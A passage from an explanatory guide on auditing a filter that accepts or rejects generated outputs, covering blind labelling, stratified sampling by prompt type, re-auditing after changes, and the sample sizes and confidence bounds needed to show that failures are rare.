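Precision is 95%, T is 81% and F is 3.8%. Auditing only the accepted outputs would have shown the 95% precision but not the 9,000 good outputs that the filter rejected. The estimates are rough, since 20 bad outputs out of 400 are compatible with a true share of about 3% to 8%.

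Reviewers shouldn't know which outputs the filter accepted, since this could influence their labels. If the system resamples, the sample of accepted outputs should come from those it returned, because hard prompts make up a larger share of these than of accepted single draws.

The audit should report results separately by type of prompt and by difficulty. Suppose 96% of accepted outputs answer routine prompts and 2% of these are bad, while 30% of the accepted outputs for other prompts are bad. Overall, only 3.1% of accepted outputs are bad. A random sample of 400 would contain about 16 outputs for the rarer prompts, too few for a useful estimate. The developer can instead label 200 outputs of each type, then weight each result by that type's share of accepted outputs to recover the overall figure.

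The mix of prompts can change, which is another reason to separate the results. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested detectors of language models' false statements on different mixtures of subjects. With the standard calibration method, the detectors caught about the intended share of false statements on average, but that share varied more between mixtures than with a method that adapts to the subject.

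The filter needs a new audit whenever the generator, prompts or generation settings change. To catch gradual changes between audits, the developer can keep labelling a small random share of both accepted and rejected outputs, as Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm does.

### Showing that failures are rare

Finding no bad outputs in a sample doesn't show that there are none. If a share q of accepted outputs is bad, the chance that n random ones are all good is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest plausible rate, which is about 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If 300 random accepted outputs are all good, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs, all of them good.

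Each failure in the sample raises the requirement:

| Bad outputs found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Labels needed to show under 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |

The developer should fix the sample size in advance. If they find a failure at 30,000 labels and keep labelling until the figures pass, the filter has had several chances to pass by luck, so the confidence is less than 95%.

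Labelling only suspicious outputs, such as those just above the threshold, finds failures faster but doesn't remove the need for a large random sample. If 90% of accepted outputs look safe, the developer still has to label about 27,000 of them at random, and find no failures, to show that they contribute less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate.

Labelling mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If reviewers overlook a tenth of bad outputs, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean sample of n outputs rises from 3 ÷ n to about 3.3 ÷ n. If they wrongly flag one good output in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 30 false alarms, so each flagged output needs a second, more careful review.
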